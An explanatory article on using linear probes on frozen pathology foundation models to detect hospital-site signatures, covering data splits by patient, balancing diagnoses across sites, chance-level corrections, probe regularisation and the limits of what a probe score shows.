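# Linear probing of frozen models for bias-inducing variables: method, cost and interpretation

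## Frozen models, feature vectors and hospital signatures in tissue images

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's outputs, without changing the network, to find out what information those outputs carry. In medical imaging, researchers can use a probe to check for bias before anyone builds a diagnostic tool on an existing network. The probe can show whether the outputs contain information that has no bearing on the diagnosis, such as which hospital prepared the image. A tool built on such outputs might recognise the hospital while its users believe that it recognises the disease. Much of the evidence comes from digital pathology, the study of tissue on scanned microscope slides, and often consists of a single accuracy figure. Interpreting that figure correctly requires some knowledge of how an image of tissue is converted into a row of numbers.

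### From slide to feature vector

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide, stained with haematoxylin (which turns cell nuclei blue-purple) and eosin (which turns most of the rest pink). A scanner converts the slide into a whole-slide image, which can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels (Asilian Bidgoli, Rahnamayan and colleagues, 2022, *Bias reduction in representation of histopathology images using deep feature selection*). That is far more than an image network normally takes in at once, so software cuts the image into small squares, called patches or tiles, discards those that show only bare glass, and feeds the rest to the network one by one. For each patch, the network outputs a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises what the patch looks like.

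Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) followed this routine with 19 networks in *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology*. Their patches measured 224 pixels a side, or 256 micrometres of tissue, and the vectors ranged from 384 to 1,536 numbers across networks. A slide with *N* patches and vectors of length *M* becomes a table with *N* rows and *M* columns. Some researchers then average the rows to get one vector for the whole slide.

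These networks are mostly foundation models, which developers pretrain on huge numbers of images so that others can reuse them for many tasks. Pretraining usually doesn't use labels such as diagnoses. The training task comes from the images themselves. For instance, the network may have to fill in a hidden part of a patch or match two altered copies of the same patch. GigaPath, a typical example, has about 1.1 billion parameters and learned from 1.3 billion patches from 171,000 slides, according to *AI-Based Prognostic Risk Stratification of Adult-Type Diffuse Glioma Patients from H&E-Stained Slides*.

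Few hospitals could repeat that, and most have far too few labelled slides to retrain such a network for a task of their own. The usual approach is to keep the model frozen, which means leaving its weights unchanged, and train a small downstream classifier on the feature vectors it produces. This saves a lot of computation. Neidlinger and colleagues trained 2,945 downstream models, covering 31 prediction tasks with five training rounds each, without retraining any of the 19 networks. But every downstream classifier starts from the same vectors, so if those vectors contain information about which hospital a slide came from, that information is passed to every task.

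### How a hospital marks its slides

Images of the same kind of tumour can look noticeably different when different hospitals process the tissue. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal et al., 2021) describes several causes. Laboratories either freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin, and each method leaves different artefacts. Staining varies with the recipe and the time the slide spends in the stain. Scanners differ in calibration, resolution and magnification, and the software that saves the images may compress them by different amounts. Together, these differences form a site signature, where "site" means the hospital, laboratory or biobank that supplied the tissue.

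Section thickness also belongs on the list, since laboratories choose their own, generally between 2 and 5 micrometres. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) cut 16 thyroid specimens at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 micrometres, using one technician, one cutting machine, one staining batch and one scanner to limit other variation. Thicker sections were darker, blurrier and higher in contrast. The effect was smaller within the range laboratories use, where contrast differed significantly from the 3-micrometre reference at 5 micrometres but not at 2 or 4.

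The PLISM dataset contains 46 types of human tissue under 13 staining protocols, each scanned on seven machines, so it can be used to compare the effects of stain and scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports how often a patch's feature vector lay closest to that of its counterpart, among 256 candidates, when only the stain or only the scanner changed. Across seven foundation models, the match succeeded 75 to 98% of the time after a change of scanner and 56 to 83% after a change of stain. Stain appears to affect the features more, though the comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because each stain needed a fresh section with slightly different cells.

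The signature also reflects differences between patients, because hospitals serve different populations and treat different stages of disease, and some of this is visible in the tissue. This part of the signature is real biology, so it is hard to classify as an error.

Hospital signatures would matter little if every site supplied the same mix of diagnoses. But suppose hospital A sends 900 tumour slides and 100 normal ones, and hospital B sends the reverse. A classifier that has learned only to tell A's stain from B's, and labels all of A's slides tumour and all of B's normal, is right 90% of the time. It will score just as well on held-out slides from A and B, but will be much less accurate at a third hospital. A pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general is called a shortcut, and the hospital is then a bias-inducing variable, or confounder. *Do Center Biases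 Propagate?* (2026) experimentally strengthened the correlation between centre and label, and found that the accuracy of slide classifiers fell consistently as it did so.

The largest worry concerns The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US government-funded cancer catalogue. A great many pathology models have been trained or tested on its public archive of more than 20,000 slide images. More than 140 institutions supplied the tissue, in very unequal proportions. Each of TCGA's source-site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type, so the code alone is enough to identify the cancer type. Merging the codes by institution only partly solves this problem. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) merged them and counted 141 sites, 57 of which had supplied only one type of cancer.

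### Where the test comes from

The probe is older than its use in pathology. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, trace its rise to a series of papers from 2015 onwards, many of them about language. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the linear version for image networks. They took the features *h* at one layer and fitted

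$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

For each possible answer, the probe computes a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant. The softmax function then turns these sums into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only the weights *W* and the constants *b* and leaves the network unchanged, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. The fitting problem is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

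Their own probes mostly predicted the categories that the network had to learn. In ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. But they note that the labels could be anything, and that a probe can be used to answer the question "Is there any information about factor ___ present in this part of the model?" In a site probe, that factor is the hospital. They also found that, in a network for handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good score does not show that training put the information there.

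Howard and colleagues trained Xception, a network pretrained on everyday photographs, to identify the site that tumour patches came from, using six TCGA cancer types. They split the patients into three parts, with every site represented in each, and tested on each part in turn after training on the other two. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the network ranks a random slide from a given site above a random slide from elsewhere. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Averaged over sites, the AUROC ranged from 0.964 in squamous lung cancer to 0.998 in clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only clinical data such as age, ancestry and stage averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the result.

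Colour normalisation, the standard remedy, adjusts every image towards a common palette. It lowered the scores modestly, but the average stayed above 0.85 for all six cancers with every method Howard and colleagues tried. Texture offers a partial explanation, since measures of it still differed strongly between sites after the colours had moved closer together.

The more consequential experiment concerned reported accuracy. Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features, and scored each network in two ways. Standard cross-validation mixes slides from every site into both training and test data. Preserved-site cross-validation puts all of a site's patients into the same part, so that no network faces a test slide from a hospital it has trained on. Random assignment of whole sites would leave the parts lopsided, with most of the positive cases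 perhaps in one of them. An optimiser therefore chooses the assignment. With $m_{s,c}=1$ if site *s* goes into part *c* (and 0 otherwise), and $n_{s,f}$ patients at site *s* in category *f*, it minimises

$$\sum_{f,c}\Big(\sum_s m_{s,c}\,n_{s,f}-\frac{1}{k}\sum_s n_{s,f}\Big)^2$$

over *k* parts, on condition that each site goes into exactly one. In words, every part should hold as near as possible to an equal share of each category.

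The AUROC dropped by 0.069 on average when no site's images were in both the training and test sets. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under standard cross-validation, 51 were predicted less accurately and 20 were no longer detectable. Accuracy changed little for features with a visible basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade or oestrogen-receptor status in breast cancer. The AUROC for genetic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to chance.

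Such a drop can also occur because the new hospital's colours are unfamiliar, even if the network never used the hospital as a shortcut. Howard and colleagues report one result that tests more directly for a shortcut. At the University of Chicago, the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry, networks trained under standard cross-validation wrongly assigned African ancestry more often than networks trained without Chicago's slides. This error would be expected if the networks used the hospital to predict ancestry. The evidence is thin, however, because the 2,206 patches compared came from only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry.

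Howard and colleagues recommend keeping each site's images entirely in either the training set or the test set whenever the outcome varies between sites. This prevents site-specific shortcuts from raising the test score, but the network can still learn them from the sites in its training data. The split also suits only the diagnostic task. A probe for site needs training examples from every site, because it cannot identify a site it was not trained on.

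Dehkharghanian and colleagues combined the two lines of work by testing whether sites could be predicted from the features of networks that had not been trained to recognise them. They used 8,579 TCGA slides and two frozen networks with the same architecture: DenseNet121, trained on everyday photographs, and KimiaNet, trained on TCGA slides labelled by cancer type. Each network turned a patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, with about 55 patches per slide. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the site from these vectors, using roughly 90% of the slides for training and 10% for testing, and repeated the split 30 times. Patients with more than one slide appeared only in the training data, so that the classifier could not predict the site by recognising a patient. The small network had two hidden layers, of 500 and 200 units, so it was a nonlinear probe and more powerful than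 Alain and Bengio's.

To keep the big contributors from dominating the average, they ran large and small sites separately.

| Sites | Number of sites | DenseNet121 features | KimiaNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of slides each | 24 | 70% | 86% |
| Fewer slides | 117 | 53% | 75% |

The lower figures for small sites do not show that small sites leave fainter signatures, because the classifier had to choose among 117 sites instead of 24 and had on average fewer than 20 slides per site to learn from, against more than 260. Random guessing among 117 sites would be right less than 1% of the time, so 53% is arguably the more striking result. Results also varied widely between individual sites. The classifier on DenseNet121 features had an F1 score, which combines missed slides and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.98 for the company Indivumed, whose slides share a purplish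 stain whatever the organ, and 0.24 for Emory University.

To check whether the classifier was predicting the site by identifying the cancer type, Dehkharghanian and colleagues repeated the test within each of 30 cancer types. KimiaNet's features still gave higher site accuracy than DenseNet121's in every type, by 14% on average.

### Present, decodable, used

The weakest claim these studies support is that something in the pixels differs systematically between sites. Howard and colleagues established this for TCGA, using a network whose weights were trained to predict site.

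To say that site is decodable from the features is to say that a stated classifier can predict it, above chance, from the vectors of patients it was not trained on. Dehkharghanian and colleagues showed this for two older networks. Linear probes have since recovered the medical centre of most patches from every pathology foundation model in a 2026 benchmark, according to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*. Decodable implies present, for a reason that Alain and Bengio take from information theory. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* cannot hold more information about *X* than *Y* does:

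$$X \to Y \to Z \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Let *X* be the site, *Y* the image and *Z* the feature vector. A frozen model can lose information about the site but cannot add any, so if a linear classifier can recover *X* from *Z*, the image must contain information about the site. The classifier can still fail when the image contains that information, because the model may discard the signature or leave it in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the second case by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of raw computer code for the same animal. The code holds more information, but a person who needs to recognize the lion in time to escape cannot use it.

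A model uses site information if altering that information changes its predictions. This is what matters to patients, and a probe does not test it. Barez and colleagues point out that a network's features can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. They consider probes suitable for auditing features for sensitive information, but not for drawing conclusions about what a model relies on. By that standard, Dehkharghanian and colleagues go too far when they infer from KimiaNet's higher site accuracy that it used site to classify cancers. It may have, but training on TCGA slides could also have improved its features for stain and texture in general, making site easier to predict as a side effect.

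Their image search experiment comes closer to showing that site information is used. For each of ten prostate cancer slides from the University of Pittsburgh, they retrieved the five most similar among 40 prostate slides, measured by distance between KimiaNet's feature vectors. Of the 50 results, 43 came from Pittsburgh, compared with the 10 or so they expected. Every number in the vector counts toward this distance, including those that encode the stain. A downstream classifier learns its own weights and may give those numbers almost no weight, so the search engine's dependence on site does not establish whether a classifier built on the same features would also depend on it.

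## Choosing the images, the labels and the split

To probe a frozen model for site, a researcher needs images, a site label for each one, and a split into training and test data. Each choice can change the probe's accuracy substantially, even though the features stay the same. The split is the easiest to get wrong because pathology data are nested, with patches within slides, slides within patients, and patients within sites.

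### Why the split must be by patient

Patches from one slide share a section thickness, a stain bath, a scan and a patient, so their feature vectors resemble one another whichever hospital the slide came from. Suppose two sites supply ten slides each, all from different patients, and the features identify the slide but have nothing in common across a site. If a researcher shuffles all the patches and sets a fifth aside for testing, nearly every test patch has many patches from its own slide in the training data. The probe can then score near 100% just by learning which site each of the 20 slides came from. A linear probe can do this because feature vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and in 19 or more dimensions a flat boundary can divide 20 points in any way, barring unlucky alignments.

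If the researcher keeps all of a patient's patches on the same side of the split, every test slide is new to the probe. Nothing it learned about the training slides helps, so it scores near 50%, which is correct because these features contain no site signature. "Decodable" therefore has to mean predictable in patients the probe was not trained on.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, simulated the same problem with repeated measurements from patients and healthy volunteers. Rewritten for slides, and leaving out a term common to all records, their model of one feature is

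$$y_{s,r} = a\,\beta_s + b\,u_s + c\,v_{s,r}.$$

Here $y_{s,r}$ is the feature's value for patch *r* on slide *s*, and $\beta_s$ is +1 or −1 depending on the site. The random numbers $u_s$ and $v_{s,r}$ are drawn once per slide and once per patch, respectively. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* set the strength of the site, slide and patch effects. In the example above, *a* is zero and *b* is much larger than *c*. Saeb and colleagues found that splitting records at random underestimated the true error, most severely with few subjects, because a classifier can tell four people apart more easily than 32.

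Real pathology features carry strong slide signatures. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) used 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Classifiers using features from seven foundation models identified the slide 81 to 90% of the time, against 11% by chance. Differences between hospitals cannot have helped, because all the slides came from one hospital. The slide signature also inflated scores for tumour grade. Classifiers averaged 72 to 80% accuracy when trained and tested on patches from the same slide, but only 47 to 60% on a slide left out of training.

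In *AI slipping on tiles*, Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019) measured the leak directly by giving patients random labels. Every patch from a patient got the same label, so the classifier could only learn to recognise patients. On a set of breast tumour images from 82 patients, it reached a Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect) of 0.35 when they split by patch and −0.07 when they split by patient. With the true labels, splitting by patch inflated scores by up to 41%, but both splits gave nearly perfect scores when the task was to tell 11 healthy tissues apart. The leak matters most when the real signal is weak, so a random split is least reliable for the models that encode the site most weakly.

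Other kinds of medical data have the same problem. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* reports that, in a depression dataset, a classifier trained only to recognise people from their brain waves reproduced their diagnoses perfectly when each predicted identity was replaced with that person's diagnosis. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites a study in which random splits of brain MRI slices inflated accuracy by 29 to 55%.

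Researchers can test for this leak in existing data by shuffling the labels among subjects many times, keeping the random split of records, and comparing the resulting scores with the original one. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to voice recordings from 22 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease. The shuffled labels gave a typical AUROC of 0.95. The true labels did no better, so the classifier had learned little beyond who was speaking. A site probe that still scores well after this shuffling is recognising patients. The test requires each subject to have a single label, which is usually true of site.

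The images have to be split by patient, because splitting by slide is not always enough. Ebbert and Della Corte point out that a prostate biopsy typically yields 10 to 12 tissue cores, so one patient may contribute several slides with similar tissue and processing.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that a random split is valid when records are independent and identically distributed, and that splitting by subject can break this condition because the split then depends on the data. The mathematics is sound, but the premise fails here because patches from one slide are not independent. A related and stronger objection is that with few patients, a split by patient may leave the training set without some of the variation in the test set, which would make the score too low. Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw signs of this in their own data,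 though not enough to explain the gap in scores between the two kinds of split, and they recommend recruiting more subjects.

### Why a site probe cannot hold out whole sites

A common rule is to split the data at the highest level of the hierarchy, as *Colon Tumor Discrimination* advises for repeated measurements of biopsies. In multi-hospital data that level is the site, and Howard and colleagues follow the rule for diagnostic classifiers by using preserved-site cross-validation.

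The data for a site probe cannot be split by site, because the probe must be trained on examples from every site. The highest workable level for the split is one below the label, which for site is the patient. Ebbert and Della Corte predicted slide identity, so they could only split by patch, which was legitimate for that label.

Even when the data are split by patient, two patients on opposite sides of the split may share a stain bath, because laboratories process slides in batches. Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) found a similar batch effect in brain scans in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*. One site, Peking, collected three batches with identical scanners and settings, yet the third batch formed a distinct cluster in one model's features. If most of a hospital's slides come from one or two batches, a probe may detect the batch rather than the hospital and fail on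 slides that the hospital prepares next year. Holding out whole batches would test this, if the laboratory recorded them and each site has several.

### Balancing the diagnosis across sites

Even with a clean split, a probe can identify a hospital from what it treats. If hospital A supplies only tumours and hospital B only normal tissue, a probe that detects tumour will name the hospital correctly every time. More generally, let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the proportions of tumour slides at two sites with equal numbers of slides. A probe that can detect tumour perfectly, and nothing else, has an accuracy of at most

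$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_A - p_B|}{2}.$$

If A's slides are all tumour and B's are half tumour, that gives 75% with no site signature at all.

CAMELYON16, a public set of lymph node slides from women with breast cancer, does well by this measure. Its 400 slides come from two Dutch hospitals, Radboud and University Medical Center Utrecht. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) counts 150 normal and 95 tumour slides from Radboud, and 89 normal and 65 tumour slides from Utrecht. Tumour slides make up 39% of the Radboud set and 42% of the Utrecht set, so predicting the hospital from tumour status alone would be correct about 52% of the time.

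With several diagnoses, it is harder to work out how accurately a probe could name the centre from the diagnosis alone. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, chose five TCGA centres and five cancer types, each from a different organ. They took ten slides for each available combination and ten patches per slide. Five of the 25 combinations were missing, which left 2,000 patches in 20 equal groups. The organ therefore gives some information about the centre. For example, no lung patch came from the Greater Poland Cancer Center. But a probe that recognised only the organ would have to name one centre per organ, so it could get at most five of the 20 groups right, or 25%. Always answering "Asterand", a centre that supplied all five cancers, would give the same accuracy. The missing combinations cannot produce high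 accuracy by themselves, though they can help a probe that also has other clues.

De Jong and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation but do not state whether they kept all ten patches from a slide in the same fold. If they did not, about seven of the other nine patches from a test patch's slide would have been in the training data.

To keep diagnosis from affecting the probe's score, researchers can match patients so that each site has a similar mix of cancer type, stage and other recorded variables. They can also take equal numbers of patches from each class at every site, as Kömen and colleagues did in a separate experiment with seven normal and seven tumour slides per CAMELYON16 hospital. Equal numbers prevent the probe from scoring higher by detecting tumour, but one hospital's tumours may still be more advanced than the other's. Both methods discard data, and neither works for a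 site that supplied only one class.

Probing within a single class is stricter. The researcher trains and tests the probe on only tumour patches or only normal patches, so the presence of tumour cannot reveal the site. Tao and colleagues did this using features from the frozen model SwiFT, on functional brain scans from two sites in a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

| Data from the two sites | What the classifier predicted | Accuracy |
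|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls only | Site | 100% |
| Patients only | Site | 100% |
| Controls from one site, patients from the other | Site and diagnosis at once | 100% |
| Controls and patients from both sites | Diagnosis | 61% |

On its own, the third row could be mistaken for the result of an excellent ADHD test. The first two rows show that site is enough to produce this result, and the last row shows how poorly the same features predict diagnosis when both sites supply both groups. These two sites were probably easy to separate, because one of them was the only site in the study with a Philips scanner.

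Some variables, such as age, are hard to balance exactly. If they were recorded, a researcher can instead estimate their effect on each feature and subtract it before probing. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, did this for age, sex and diagnosis in brain MRI, and the site score kept at least 95% of its value.

### A worked example: TCGA-LUSC-5

Kömen and colleagues' TCGA-LUSC-5 dataset puts most of this into practice. It covers only one cancer, squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, and five of the sites that had contributed most. They took up to 50 patients from each site and one slide of the primary tumour from each patient. All the tissue was fixed in formalin and embedded in paraffin, which removes the difference between frozen and fixed tissue. Because each patient has only one slide, splitting by slide also splits by patient.

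Kömen and colleagues cut the resulting 210 slides into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, or 128 micrometres a side. The amount of usable tissue varied greatly between slides. With every patch included, Prince Charles Hospital in Australia would have supplied about 38% of the data and Indivumed 7%, and a probe could have reached about 38% accuracy by always predicting Prince Charles. They therefore aimed for 50,000 patches per site, divided evenly among its slides, and took every patch from slides that had too few. This gave about 250,000 patches and a chance level close to 20%.

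| Site | Slides | Average patches available per slide | Patches sought per slide | Tumours in an upper lobe | Stage IIIB or IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 37 | 7,351 | 1,351 | 14 | 0 |
| International Genomics Consortium | 41 | 2,577 | 1,220 | 24 | 0 |
| Indivumed | 38 | 2,520 | 1,316 | 19 | 12 |
| Prince Charles Hospital | 44 | 11,320 | 1,136 | 21 | 3 |
| Asterand Bioscience | 50 | 6,983 | 1,000 | 35 | 0 |

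They then split the patients into 60% for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 30% for testing. The test set had about 75,000 patches, but these came from only about 63 patients, or roughly 13 per site. The uncertainty of the score depends far more on the number of patients than on the number of patches.

Kömen and colleagues also published a table of four clinical variables for each site: the exact diagnosis, the part of the lung, the T stage (the size and local spread of the tumour) and the overall stage. They describe the distributions as similar but acknowledge that stage varies somewhat. Diagnosis is similar across sites, since at least 90% of the slides at every site have the same diagnosis, with no subtype specified. Stage is less even, as Indivumed supplied 11 of the 14 stage IIIB tumours and the only stage IV tumour. Location also differs, with 70% of Asterand's tumours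 in an upper lobe against 38% of the Mayo Clinic's, although the Mayo Clinic left the lobe unspecified for nine patients.

The largest difference in the table may come mostly from how Indivumed and Asterand recorded tumour stage. Indivumed recorded 28 of its 38 tumours as plain T2, while Asterand recorded one as T2 and 21 as T2a or T2b. With the three categories merged, the shares are 74% and 44%, a much smaller but still real gap.

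The table also gives a rough upper bound on how much stage could contribute. If a probe could read the exact overall stage from a single patch, which is implausible, and always named the site where that stage was most common, it would be right about 34% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A score far above 34% needs another explanation. However, the table omits age, sex and smoking, and Kömen and colleagues say that unknown biological differences may account for part of the signatures they found.

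### How many sites, and how many slides

The number of sites sets the score that guessing would earn. Rahbar corrects for this with

$$d = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{bAcc} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}\right),$$

where *K* is the number of sites and bAcc is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each site. A balanced accuracy of 80% becomes 0.60 with two sites, 0.75 with five and 0.79 with 24. The formula makes scores only roughly comparable, because adding sites also adds chances for confusion. Two hospitals with the same scanner and the same stain supplier will be harder to tell apart than two that share neither.

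The choice of sites also affects the result. Sildnes, Shvetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images*, followed Kömen and colleagues in probing only the five largest sites for lung squamous cancer, because a probe needs many examples of each class. They ranked sites by number of usable patches, which favours hospitals that send large pieces of tissue, and their five sites partly differed from Kömen and colleagues' five. Either way, the results come from large suppliers. One of the five sites in TCGA-LUSC-5 is Indivumed, whose purplish slides Dehkharghanian and colleagues' classifier recognised almost without fail. Kömen and colleagues concede that the site differences in their datasets were already known to be stark, so their scores may be a poor guide to hospitals with subtler differences.

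More slides per site help in a way that more patches do not. In the model above, take *m* slides per site and *n* patches per slide. The site's average feature value, which the probe has to estimate from its training data, then has a variance of

$$\frac{b^2}{m} + \frac{c^2}{mn}.$$

Extra patches shrink only the second term. If *b* and *c* are both 1, ten slides with 100 patches each give a variance of 0.101. Using 100 times as many patches lowers it to 0.100, while doubling the number of slides halves it. Saeb and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of subjects in real phone-sensor data, which a classifier used to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. When they split the data by person, the error fell from 27% with two people to about 7% with 30.

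A low site score from a handful of slides may mean that the features carry little information about the site, or that the probe had too few slides to learn it. Either could explain the lower accuracy for Dehkharghanian and colleagues' small sites.

The shortage can make it impossible to test rare variables. TCGA-LUSC-5 has three patients with papillary squamous carcinoma, which would leave about two for training and one for testing. Rahbar skips any comparison in which a category has fewer than four people, which is a low threshold. Sildnes and colleagues restrict their probe to variables with many samples per class, and suggest repeating the test over different splits when classes are small. Repeating the test doesn't help when every sample has the same value. Sildnes and colleagues note that the same type of Aperio scanner digitised all of TCGA's lung squamous slides, so nobody can use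 those slides to test whether a model's features reveal the scanner type.

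## Training the classifier and reading its score

After fixing the split, a researcher runs every patch through the frozen model, stores the feature vectors and fits a small classifier to them. The fitting is routine, but interpreting the score takes more care because an accuracy of 90% can be a precise or imprecise estimate, depending on how many patients supplied the test patches.

### Fitting the probe

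The first step puts the features on a common scale. For each feature *j*, the researcher computes the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ over the training data, and converts every raw value $h_{ij}$ to

$$x_{ij} = \frac{h_{ij}-\mu_j}{s_j}.$$

Without this step, the features that vary most would dominate the fit. Validation and test patches get the same $\mu_j$ and $s_j$, because recomputing them with the test patients included would leak information about those patients into training. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule when probing language models, and also sets $s_j$ to 1 for any feature that never varies, to avoid dividing by zero.

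The probe itself is Alain and Bengio's softmax classifier. Written out for *K* sites, the probability that it assigns to site *k* is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{\,w_k\cdot x + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,w_j\cdot x + b_j}}.$$

If the weighted sums for three sites are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training searches for the weights and constants that minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

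where $y_i$ is the true site of patch *i*. The first term is the cross-entropy, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true site. A patch adds 0.41 if that probability was 67%, 1.61 if it was 20% (a guess among five sites) and 4.61 if it was 1%, so confident mistakes are expensive. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

The researcher cannot choose λ from the training data, because the probe always fits them best with no penalty. The researcher therefore tries several values and keeps the one that works best on the validation patients. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026), a study of models for brain-wave recordings, tried seven values, each ten times the last. In 45 of its 120 fits, the best value was at one end of the range, so a value outside the range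 might have worked better. After choosing λ, Gao and colleagues refit the probe on the training and validation data together, so that the validation examples also contribute to the final fit.

Tuning the penalty matters most when the label is hard to predict. Over 36 combinations of language model and dataset, Gao and colleagues gained 3.1 percentage points on average by tuning it instead of fixing it. For one of the smaller models, tuning made almost no difference on the easiest dataset (99.5% against 99.6%) but raised accuracy from 73.4% to 80.0% on a harder one. Their fixed penalty is equivalent to C = 1 in the scikit-learn software package, the setting Rahbar used for the brain-scan probes. A site score well below 100% at C = 1 may therefore be somewhat too low.

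Kömen and colleagues limited the weights by stopping early and report no penalty on them. They trained the probe with Adam, which updates the weights in small steps and adapts the step size for each weight. The initial learning rate, which scales the steps, was 0.001. Each step used a batch of 128 patches, and training ran for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. With about 150,000 training patches, that is roughly 1,170 steps per epoch and 23,000 in all. They kept the version of the probe with the lowest loss on the validation patients.

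Finally, the researcher scores the chosen probe once on the held-out patients. If the researcher tries ten versions on those patients and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The same is true if the researcher uses the test patients to make any other choice, such as which layer of the network to read. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that process video and text, chose both the layer and the penalty using an inner round of held-out groups, so the test groups influenced neither.

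### Why training accuracy means nothing with few samples

A linear probe can fit a small dataset perfectly whatever the labels are. The reason is a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take *p* points in *d* dimensions, in general position, which means that they have no special alignment such as three on one line. The number of ways to divide them into two groups with a flat boundary is

$$C(p,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

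*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives an equivalent formula by adding points one at a time. Each labelling of the existing points that a flat boundary can produce extends to two labellings if a boundary that produces it can also pass exactly through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly puts the point on either side. Otherwise, it extends to only one. Counting both cases at every step gives the sum above.

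When *p* is at most *d* + 1, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and comes to $2^p$, the number of possible labellings. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points under all eight labellings. For four points at the corners of a square, it can separate 14 of the 16 labellings, failing only on the two where opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. At 2(*d* + 1) points, exactly half of all labellings are linearly separable.

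TCGA-LUSC-5 has about 126 training slides, and GigaPath's feature vectors have 1,536 numbers. If a researcher averages the patch vectors of each slide to get one vector per slide, a flat boundary can split up to 1,537 slides into two groups in any way. With only 126 slides, the probe will therefore reach 100% training accuracy whether the site labels are true, shuffled or random. The same holds for five sites, because with so few slides the probe can make the weighted sum for each slide's own site the largest.

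The probe could not fit all 150,000 individual patches if their labels were arbitrary, but every patch on a slide has the same site label. If the patches of each slide also sit close together in feature space, the probe is fitting something closer to 126 clusters than to 150,000 separate points, and a high training accuracy may again reflect only the slides it has memorised. Alain and Bengio warned early on that probe measurements are meaningless if the probe has so many features that it simply overfits.

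Perfect separation also leaves the cross-entropy loss without a minimum. Once a probe classifies every training patch correctly, doubling all its weights and constants changes no decision but raises the probability it assigns to each correct class, so the loss falls. As Gao and colleagues explain, the weights can grow without limit while the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. Convexity rules out false minima but doesn't guarantee that a minimum exists. Adding a penalty on the weights creates one, and early stopping ends the growth at some finite point.

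The penalty also affects which features the probe relies on. In a finite sample, almost any direction in feature space correlates slightly with the label by chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that an unpenalised probe can use such directions to decode a quantity well, even though the network does not use them. Its probes predict a number, so the results may not fully apply to site labels, but they are a reason not to read much into the individual weights of an unpenalised probe.

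### Why the probe is linear

The procedure so far does not require a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio chose one because the last layer of an ordinary classification network is linear, so a linear probe measures how suitable the features are for the simplest useful classifier. The same reasoning applies well to pathology, where researchers often put a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. If a linear probe can identify the hospital from the model's features, a linear tumour classifier trained on those features can also use that information.

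*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives a second reason for using a linear classifier in its probes of language models. A flexible classifier can score well by learning a complicated boundary that corresponds to no single direction in the features. A linear probe can only separate classes along a direction, so a good score is due more to the features.

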